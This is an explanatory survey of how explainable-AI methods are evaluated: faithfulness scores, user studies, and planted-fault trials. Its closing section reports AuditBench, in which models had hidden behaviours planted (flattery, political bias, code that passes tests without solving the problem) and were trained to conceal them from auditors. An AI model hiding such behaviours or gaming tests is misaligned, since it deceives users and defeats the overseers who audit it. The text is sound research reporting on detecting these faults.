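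Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) review 14 studies, including this one, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*. Mellado and colleagues reported pointing-game scores of 0.56 and 0.64 with methods more specific to the task, though Pesapane and colleagues caution that the studies are not directly comparable. They also point out that the lesion is not always the right region for an explanation to highlight. Klanecek and colleagues studied a model that predicts cancer years ahead. For predictions up to about a year ahead, the attributions resembled those expected from a cancer detector. Beyond three years, they reflected general characteristics of the breast, so a box around the future tumour would be a poor reference for scoring them.

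Expert boxes are a reasonable test if the map is meant to direct a radiologist to the tumour. They can also be a fairer test of faithfulness if researchers first show that the network depends on the tumour, for instance by replacing the tumour with healthy tissue and checking that the cancer score falls.

Experts' answers can also be incomplete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task together. One such task is to complete "Ann and Bob went home, and Bob gave a key to" with "Ann". An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on the components of circuits from six published analyses and described what each component did. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received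 a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

Some of the mismatches seemed to come from the experts' mistakes. One paper had described an attention head, a component that selects which words to draw information from, as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that correctly rejected the published label would have lost a point.

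The agent could also have gained points without doing any research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, it listed the components and their functions from memory. For another task, it guessed something close to the published account. Scrambling the experimental results with strong enough noise made the descriptions much worse, so the agent was not relying on memory alone.

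Haklay and colleagues propose a score that tests a grouping of attention heads against the model instead of against experts' answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The score doesn't test the agent's descriptions, so a group of interchangeable heads would score well even if the agent had misunderstood what they do.

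### How far the scores agree

If the scores in a family measured the same thing, they would rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 17 methods and 20 scores on images, 3D scans and 3D shapes, producing about 327,000 saliency maps. The table gives some of the ranks for images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), on five scores meant to measure faithfulness. IROF deletes whole patches of the image in order of importance, and ROAD fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours.

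| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Kernel SHAP | 16 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 16 |

Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting images. LRP Attention, which traces relevance back through the attention layers of a transformer, ranked first by ROAD but second to last by IROF. A supporter or critic of LRP Attention could therefore choose whichever score favored their view.

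Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks that different scores gave a method varied less than random ranks. They did in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. Consistent ranks don't necessarily mean that a method is good, since most of the faithfulness scores ranked Kernel SHAP among the worst methods for images.

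Rankings may also change from one network or dataset to another. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between networks and datasets of the same kind. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), which covers eight methods, six network designs and four datasets, reports that rankings can differ between settings and were consistent mainly between snapshots of the same network at different stages of training. The results may differ because Klein and colleagues compared ranks after combining many results, which smooths out variation, while the other study used only two deletion tests. A developer with one network and one score is closer to the second study's situation.

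*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that researchers have found faithfulness scores inconsistent and suspect that they measure different aspects of an explanation. A small example shows how this can happen. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for explanations that pick out a set of important inputs R:

sufficiency = f(all inputs) − f(only R), where lower is better;

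comprehensiveness = f(all inputs) − f(all except R), where higher is better.

The function f = 2 × max(a, b) + c outputs 3 when all its inputs are 1. Suppose one explanation picks a, another picks c, and removed inputs are set to 0. Keeping only a lowers the output by 1, to 2, while keeping only c lowers it by 2, to 1. A smaller drop means better sufficiency, so a scores better. Removing a leaves the output at 3, because b is still 1, while removing c lowers it to 2. A larger drop means better comprehensiveness, so here c scores better. The two scores disagree because sufficiency measures how much of the output an input can produce alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much of the output is lost without it.

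Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of the measures infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. Anyone who uses a score should justify those choices based on the explanation's purpose.

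Klein and colleagues favour using many scores, averaging the ranks and reporting how far the ranks differ. This makes it harder to pick a flattering score. By this procedure, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability. But if the scores measure different things, the average rank does not show which method is best for any particular purpose. Averaging is reasonable for a general-purpose software library. A lender or a hospital, which knows what it needs people to learn from the explanation, would do better to follow Shanklin and colleagues.

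A more basic check is whether each score is reliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics*, warn that scores for saliency maps, like the maps themselves, often rest on intuition. They propose testing the scores with methods that psychologists use to assess questionnaires. Tomsett and colleagues had already applied such tests and found that the scores did not all measure the same kind of faithfulness.

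### How far the methods agree

Explanation methods also disagree about individual predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks, the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5, although people widely treat these methods as interchangeable. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) describes similar results for language models that summarise news. On 500 articles, DeepLIFT and the models' attention weights agreed with each other most, and LIME agreed least with the other methods.

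*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that such disagreement alone proves little, because many methods calculate different quantities, as the gradient and the Shapley value did for the hand-built network. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and fill in missing values in the same way, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from approximation. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps. Large differences between two runs of one method with the same settings are a clearer sign of a problem.

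This defends the methods well, but not how people use them. Someone who receives a list of the three most important features usually doesn't know which quantity the scores measure, and another method would have given them a different list. Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either, because methods such as LIME and SHAP both work by altering the input and can share the same errors. Nauta and colleagues therefore class agreement between methods, like agreement with expert labels, as evidence of coherence.

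### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably answer some of the questions people use them for. Better scores may therefore not identify a method that people can rely on for every purpose.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline:

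Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. Developers often present both properties as advantages.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the feature's score and has to choose. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models whose output rises, and specificity the lowest chance among all models whose output falls. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

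specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near x, such as responding to the feature and ignoring it.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, for any behavior near x, the set of possible models includes one that behaves that way near x and is a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

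A model with one feature shows why it is true. Let x = 1 and let the baseline be 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Now compare

f(x) = |x − 1/2| and g(x) = −|x − 1/2|.

The functions f and g both get a score of 0, because each has the same output at x = 1 as at the baseline, x = 0. But raising x above 1 raises f and lowers g. A model with a constant output would also get 0. The score correctly describes the difference in output between the baseline and x = 1, but not how the output changes just above 1.

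The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map.

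Given these results, a rejected applicant should not conclude from a positive SHAP score for income that earning more would help, and an engineer should not conclude from a score of zero that the model ignores a feature. The results do not show that SHAP miscalculates its scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording the outputs, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. This is more dependable than any attribution score, but the user has to know which feature to test, and a saliency map can help by suggesting one.

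## Experiments with people who receive the explanations

The same saliency map may suggest the right feature to one person but not to another, so researchers have to test it with people. In a user study, participants receive explanations and the researchers measure what they then think or do. Such studies are rare and differ a lot. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 of them and identified 30 qualities that researchers had tried to measure. Only 19 used a questionnaire or other framework that another study in the sample also used.

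### What participants do

In a prediction task, participants see explanations of some of a model's outputs and then predict its output on new inputs. This measures how well they understand the model, including its mistakes. For example, if a network labels a husky as a wolf, "wolf" is the correct answer.

In a decision task, participants use the model's help to answer a question about the world, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Their accuracy depends on the explanation, but also on how good the model is and how much they already know. In some studies, participants take the test without the model. Warren and colleagues taught non-experts to judge blood alcohol levels, then tested them on new cases. People who had learned from counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group.

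In a rating task, participants say how much they trust, understand or like an explanation, or how likely they are to act on it. Herlocker and colleagues tested 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation by asking people how likely they were to see the film. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that explanations that pointed to similar viewers did best. A company that wants people to watch more films can use this result directly, but the result doesn't show whether the viewers would enjoy the films.

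### The car that stopped beside a traffic cone

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) changed how the last part of a car's planning network scores possible paths. Their version, CW-Net, first assigns probabilities to concepts such as "close to cyclist", then computes the scores from those probabilities alone. They tested it on a real car with an experienced safety driver.

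At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display instead showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again. So the explanation had correctly shown why the planner stopped the car.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. This was sensible, because the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate safety system had stopped the car.

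The team then ran an online experiment with 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanations of these events, and the other saw a generic explanation. Both groups rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken account. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 with the generic explanation, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

But these participants did not predict anything. Someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle will be less inclined to blame the cone, even if the explanation is false. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in September 2026, did test prediction. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, participants in larger online studies based on real drives in Las Vegas predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with the explanations. The Rundown AI's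 *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet shown that people gain this insight early enough to intervene reliably.

### The group that sees the prediction alone

People who receive an explanation in a decision task usually receive the model's prediction too, and a good prediction helps by itself. Suppose people spot fake reviews 60% of the time on their own, 72% of the time when they see the prediction, and 73% of the time when they also see an explanation. The group with explanations did 13 percentage points better than people who had no help, but 12 of those points came from the prediction.

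A study of explanations needs a group that sees the model's predictions without explanations. Reporting the model's own accuracy also helps, because people with AI help often do better than people alone but no better than the AI alone (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025). Another group can receive meaningless explanations, such as randomly highlighted words. If that group also improves, the content of the real explanations may not have caused the improvement.

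In experiments by Chen and colleagues, non-experts classified census records either on their own or with AI predictions, along with saliency scores or examples of similar records. People who saw the examples did better than people working on their own, and people who saw the saliency scores did worse. By Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley's account, no group saw the predictions without an explanation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either result was due to the explanations.

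Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis of decision tasks. Of 235 reports on the right subject, Haag had to exclude 82 because they had no control group that worked either alone or with the prediction only. The analysis expresses the benefit of explanations as a standardized mean difference:

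SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy of the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy.

People given predictions with explanations were more accurate than people given no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with people given predictions alone, the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that a random person given explanations outscores a random person given only predictions about 52.5% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect.

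The true gain may be smaller still. The measured gain was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. In two earlier meta-analyses, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similarly small effect across nine articles, and Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no significant benefit from explanations across a much larger collection of experiments.

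Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so this doesn't conflict with the results for the self-driving car. People can learn a lot about how a model behaves without making better decisions, especially if its predictions were already good enough to follow.

### Liking an explanation and relying on it too much

A clinician can find an explanation convincing without diagnosing any better. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods such as saliency maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. A hospital that chose explanations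 based on which ones doctors liked could therefore end up with saliency maps that made no difference to patients.

*AI Knows Best?* summarises earlier research which found that when an AI's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people do not immediately doubt the decision and instead try to make sense of the explanation. They are more likely to question the decision if a visual and a written explanation contradict each other.

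This becomes dangerous when the prediction is wrong. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Overall accuracy can conceal this. In a yes-or-no task, let p be the share of predictions that are right, a the rate at which people accept right predictions, and b the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so

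accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are right, and people without explanations accept 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They are correct when they accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is 0.68 + 0.08, or 76%. If explanations raise the two acceptance rates to 90% and 80%, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.04, which is still 76%. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect, even though people now reject only 20% of the wrong predictions instead of 40%, a serious loss if their job is to catch the model's mistakes.

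The formula also shows how an uninformative explanation could raise accuracy. If it increases people's acceptance of right and wrong predictions equally, by δ, accuracy changes by δ × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. If p is 80%, raising acceptance by ten percentage points raises accuracy by six. Researchers should therefore report acceptance separately for right and wrong predictions, and include enough wrong predictions to measure how often people accept them.

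### The most an explanation could add

A small effect may mean that the explanations were poor, or that the task left little room for them to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes distinguishing these cases by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always picks the best action.

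The method starts with a decision, the possible states of the world, and a utility u for each combination of action a and state s. Without any information about the individual case, the ideal decision-maker picks the single action that is best on average. With the case's features x, such as an X-ray, the decision-maker can pick the best action for each case. The two expected utilities are

R_0 = max_a E[u(a, s)] and R_X = E_x[ max_a E[u(a, s) | x] ],

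and the most that any explanation could add is R_X − R_0.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth 0.5, so a biopsy is the best choice whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which gives 0.5. Now suppose the X-rays divide patients into two equal groups with a 70% and a 10% chance of disease. The ideal doctor does a biopsy only in the first group and gets an average of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so an explanation could add at most 0.1. If the chances were 45% and 35%, the X-rays would still help predict the disease, but the best choice would be to skip the biopsy in both groups, so explanations could add nothing.

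This limit depends on the X-ray and not on the explanation because the method computes the explanation from the X-ray and the prediction. An ideal decision-maker who has both would therefore learn nothing new from the explanation. Explanations can help only because real people don't use all the information they have.

How much explanations can improve people's decisions depends on how well people already do without them. Guo and colleagues calculate R_H, the utility an ideal decision-maker could get by seeing only people's decisions, and treat R_X − R_H as the gain still available. Using an ideal decision-maker corrects for consistent mistakes. If people called every fake review genuine and every genuine one fake, the ideal decision-maker could reverse their answers and be right every time. The researchers can also add the explanation to people's decisions and recalculate the utility, to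 see how much of the available gain the explanation could provide on its own. Finally, they run an experiment to measure how much people actually improve.

For heart problems on real chest X-rays, the limit was about 0.12, or a quarter of R_0. Similar cases carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but none of the explanations added much to the doctors' decisions. Guo and colleagues derived those decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports, not by running an experiment.

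The weak point of this method is estimating R_X. If every X-ray in the data is unique, the ideal decision-maker can memorise the right answer to each, and R_X looks perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs, but the estimate then depends on how the inputs are grouped. They also warn that R_X is a true limit only if the participants see the grouped information too. Participants in older studies saw the full original inputs, so they could in principle exceed it.

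### Two studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The other was Bansal and colleagues' study of product reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each kind of explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
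| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the likelier answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the likelier answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

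People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so explanations had plenty of room to help. The heatmaps and similar reviews contained enough information to provide roughly 26% to 39% of the improvement still possible over people's own decisions. With product reviews, most explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already showed, because people can easily tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, for example. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this disappointing result before the study began, and they recommend testing people without explanations first to see whether a task is worth using.

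Random highlighting also improved accuracy, by 7 points, and its interval overlaps that of the real heatmap, which makes the heatmap's good result harder to interpret. One possible reason is that any highlighting makes people accept more of the model's predictions, as in the formula above. Another is that the comparison group may not have seen the predictions. Guo and colleagues define the gain as the improvement over people who see the prediction alone, but they do not say outright whether Lai and Tan's comparison group saw it. If that group did not, the predictions themselves could account for much of the gain in all three rows.

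### Why better decisions do not show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that helped its users with unfaithful highlights. A real experiment had a roughly similar result, in which people did better with the random highlights even though these carried no information about how the model classified the hotel reviews.

If explanations helped people make better decisions than random highlights did, that would not establish faithfulness either, because any useful information about the patient can improve a diagnosis, whether or not it comes from the network. Imagine that a network detects pneumonia from the hospital's metal token, while the explanation software uses a second network to find and colour cloudy patches of lung. Radiologists would probably diagnose more accurately with these maps than with random ones, because the maps would show them real signs of disease. But every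 map would be false about the network it was supposed to explain.

Prediction tasks come closer, since the right answer is the model's output. But people can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still misunderstand how it works. Someone who believed that the earlier loan model used neighbourhood wealth would predict every decision correctly, just as the substitute model did. Researchers could expose the mistake by asking participants about altered applicants, but they could also test the explanation without participants by running the model on those applicants.

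A faithful explanation may still fail to help because it is too complicated or because people already know what it tells them. The evidence that CW-Net's explanations are faithful comes from its design, in which the concepts determine the path scores, and from removing the cone. The experiment with 120 participants showed that people took the explanation into account.

### Small samples, lay participants and simple tasks

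Most user studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. A study with two groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference d at the usual 5% level. For Haag's average of 0.09, that is more than 1,900 per group. A study with 50 per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 or more. If the true effect is small, a significant result from such a study will greatly exaggerate it. Clinicians are especially hard to recruit. Ud Din and colleagues class any study with fewer than ten as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, and call this research "methodologically fragile".

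Many of the larger studies use lay people. Guo and colleagues explain that this might underestimate the benefit of explanations, because someone who knows nothing about a task has no basis for judging whether an explanation makes sense, whereas a doctor can compare a map with what the disease usually looks like. This is a fair objection to applying the results to hospitals, but a weaker one for products that lay people will use. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the results with clinicians are mixed.

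The tasks are also simpler than real work. Haag's analysis covers only classification tasks with known answers, and leaves out time saved, mental effort and long-term learning. Results may not carry over even between simple tasks. In Chen and colleagues' study, people with saliency scores did worse on census records than people without help, but better on short biographies.

Reusable designs would help with sample size and replication, since researchers could combine results from studies that used the same task and measure. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley define standard measures for five uses of explanations. For a rejected loan applicant, for example, the measure multiplies whether the applicant follows the explanation's advice by how much following it benefits them. An explanation therefore scores zero if its advice is useless or nobody follows it. However, they tested only the first part, whether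 people follow the advice, because the study they adapted had asked people only how willing they were to act.

### Simulated participants

The same paper tests a cheaper alternative, which uses language models in place of people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley adapted five human studies, including those on blood alcohol, census records and film recommendations, and gave them to 14 models. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

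These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Of the six possible orders, one gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a random ranking has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The best evidence is from the blood alcohol study, where eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, though a random ranking would do so one time in six. In a study of how explanations help people improve a model, two Claude models came closer to reversing the human order than to matching it.

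Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley also work out when simulated rankings can be trusted. Let μ_i and μ_j be the average human scores for two explanations, and ε_i and ε_j the errors that a language model makes in reproducing them. The model is sure to rank the two correctly if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|.

A language model simulating participants can make large errors and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its errors are similar for both. When the difference among human participants is small, even slightly unequal errors can reverse the ranking. In the blood alcohol study, counterfactual explanations beat causal ones by 2.2 points, so a model that overrated the causal ones by 3 points more than the counterfactual ones would reverse the order. Explanations usually make little difference in decision tasks, so simulated participants are least reliable in the studies that most need large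 samples to detect an effect.

Collecting more simulated answers does not ensure that they match people's answers. With 100 answers per model, about 93% of the pairwise comparisons came out the same way as in that model's full results, but the full results may also differ from what people would do. Language models can also be too good at a task for explanations to help much. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley left the biographies out of their main results because the models classified them so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. They recommend using simulated participants to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace people. Guo and colleagues did replace people in one experiment, an audit of a model's training data, in which a language model made all the "human" decisions.

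## Planted-fault and retraining trials: explanations meant to control or improve a model

The audit in which Guo and colleagues used a language model in place of people was a small planted-fault trial. In such a trial, researchers put a known fault into a model, give investigators an explanation, and count how often the investigators find the fault. This is the most direct test of explanations meant for control, because people want those explanations to help them find faults.

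A planted-fault trial needs sound models as well as faulty ones, to show how often investigators report a fault that isn't there. Without them, an investigator who calls every model faulty would get a perfect score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a fault, and investigators report a fault in 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. They make 80 correct reports and 270 false ones, so only 23% of their reports are right. If they reported a fault in just 5% of the sound models, 64% of their reports would be right. Researchers should also record or limit the time spent, and compare the results with those of investigators who have the model but no explanations.

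### Birds on a blue sky

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network then distinguished skies from forests with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals, which confirmed that it had learned the planted link between animal and background.

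The study compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two answer keys. The strict key gave all the importance to the background, and the lenient key weighted the background by the map that the same method produced when the animal was absent. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, every method scored at least 0.78 with the lenient key. With the strict key, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the two variants of SmoothGrad that had scored highest with the lenient key scored below 0.08. Most of the maps marked the background, but which method scored best depended on the key.

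In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps marked the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the model.

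They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but they mostly gave its predictions as the reason, not the maps. In a separate test on birds and dogs, the map for a mislabelled training image looked much like the map from a network trained with the right label.

### A fault that nobody suspects

The testers in the 2020 study always saw maps, so the study could not show how they would have done without them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a group that saw only predictions. It also separated investigators who knew what kind of fault to look for from those who did not.

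The researchers planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in images from a single class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a network relied on the tag, for example, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched with each of the planted signals.

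The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, even if the network ignored it. On hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an answer key that marked only the tag, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound network's maps. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored slightly higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network was at fault. The blurred background was harder still, and every attribution method performed poorly on it.

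About 200 people took part in the user study, roughly half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. The table gives the median ratings.

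| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect: they lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the median for the sound model at 4. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people without a warning, and that only TCAV worked for people with one. Their conclusion is fair if the question is whether anyone would have stopped the faulty model, since a rating of 3 means undecided.

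A fault is easier to find if someone already suspects it, for several reasons. A map can only mark a tag that is in the image, so the investigator has to pick images that contain it. If 2% of X-rays carry the tag, a random sample of 20 will contain none about 67% of the time. With TCAV, the user has to name the concept in advance. A person without a particular suspicion has to treat every odd patch on every map as a possible fault.

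But someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs a map, because they can paste the tag into some images and see whether the predictions change. The researchers confirmed the fault this way. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects, but they did worst on those faults in this study.

Maps of images without the tag also contained a trace of the fault. For most methods, the faulty network's maps of untagged hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 with the sound network's maps of the same images. But an engineer has no sound copy of the network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting that some explanations may detect unknown spurious signals, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation.

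### Language models with planted behaviours

In the newest trials, researchers plant faults in language models and have other language models audit them. This makes it easy to repeat an audit hundreds of times, but the results may not apply to human auditors.

Guo and colleagues trained two small language models on online comments, one with the toxic comments and one without. The auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, had to decide whether a model had trained on toxic comments. It received an explanation that listed the top one to five features from a sparse autoencoder.

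By the study's calculation, an ideal decision-maker would need only three features to get nearly all the available information. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. So the explanations contained much more information than Qwen used. The task was also easier because Qwen was told which fault to look for. Accuracy counts both missed faults and false alarms, so the result does not show which became rarer.

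In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

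The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts and collect the answers, without examining the tested model's internals. Success rose to 58.0% when the tested model had to continue pieces of raw text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when the helper wrote the opening words of the tested model's replies. The same techniques made no difference without the helper, because the investigator seldom used them well.

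Tools that examined the models' internals helped less. They worked best on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate numbers into words, helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's internal numbers, cut overall success to 22.3% because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the investigator then pursued.

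Individual cases varied more than the averages. In one group of models, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder was added. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with two of the tools that used helper-written prompts, the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. With another model, which cheated on tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems. These were a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

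The token limit did not include what the tools returned, so the helper's prompts did not count towards it. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and always named the same ten would have succeeded on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The investigator had to come up with its own guesses, but its ten could include common faults in language models, such as flattery and self-promotion. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they do not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

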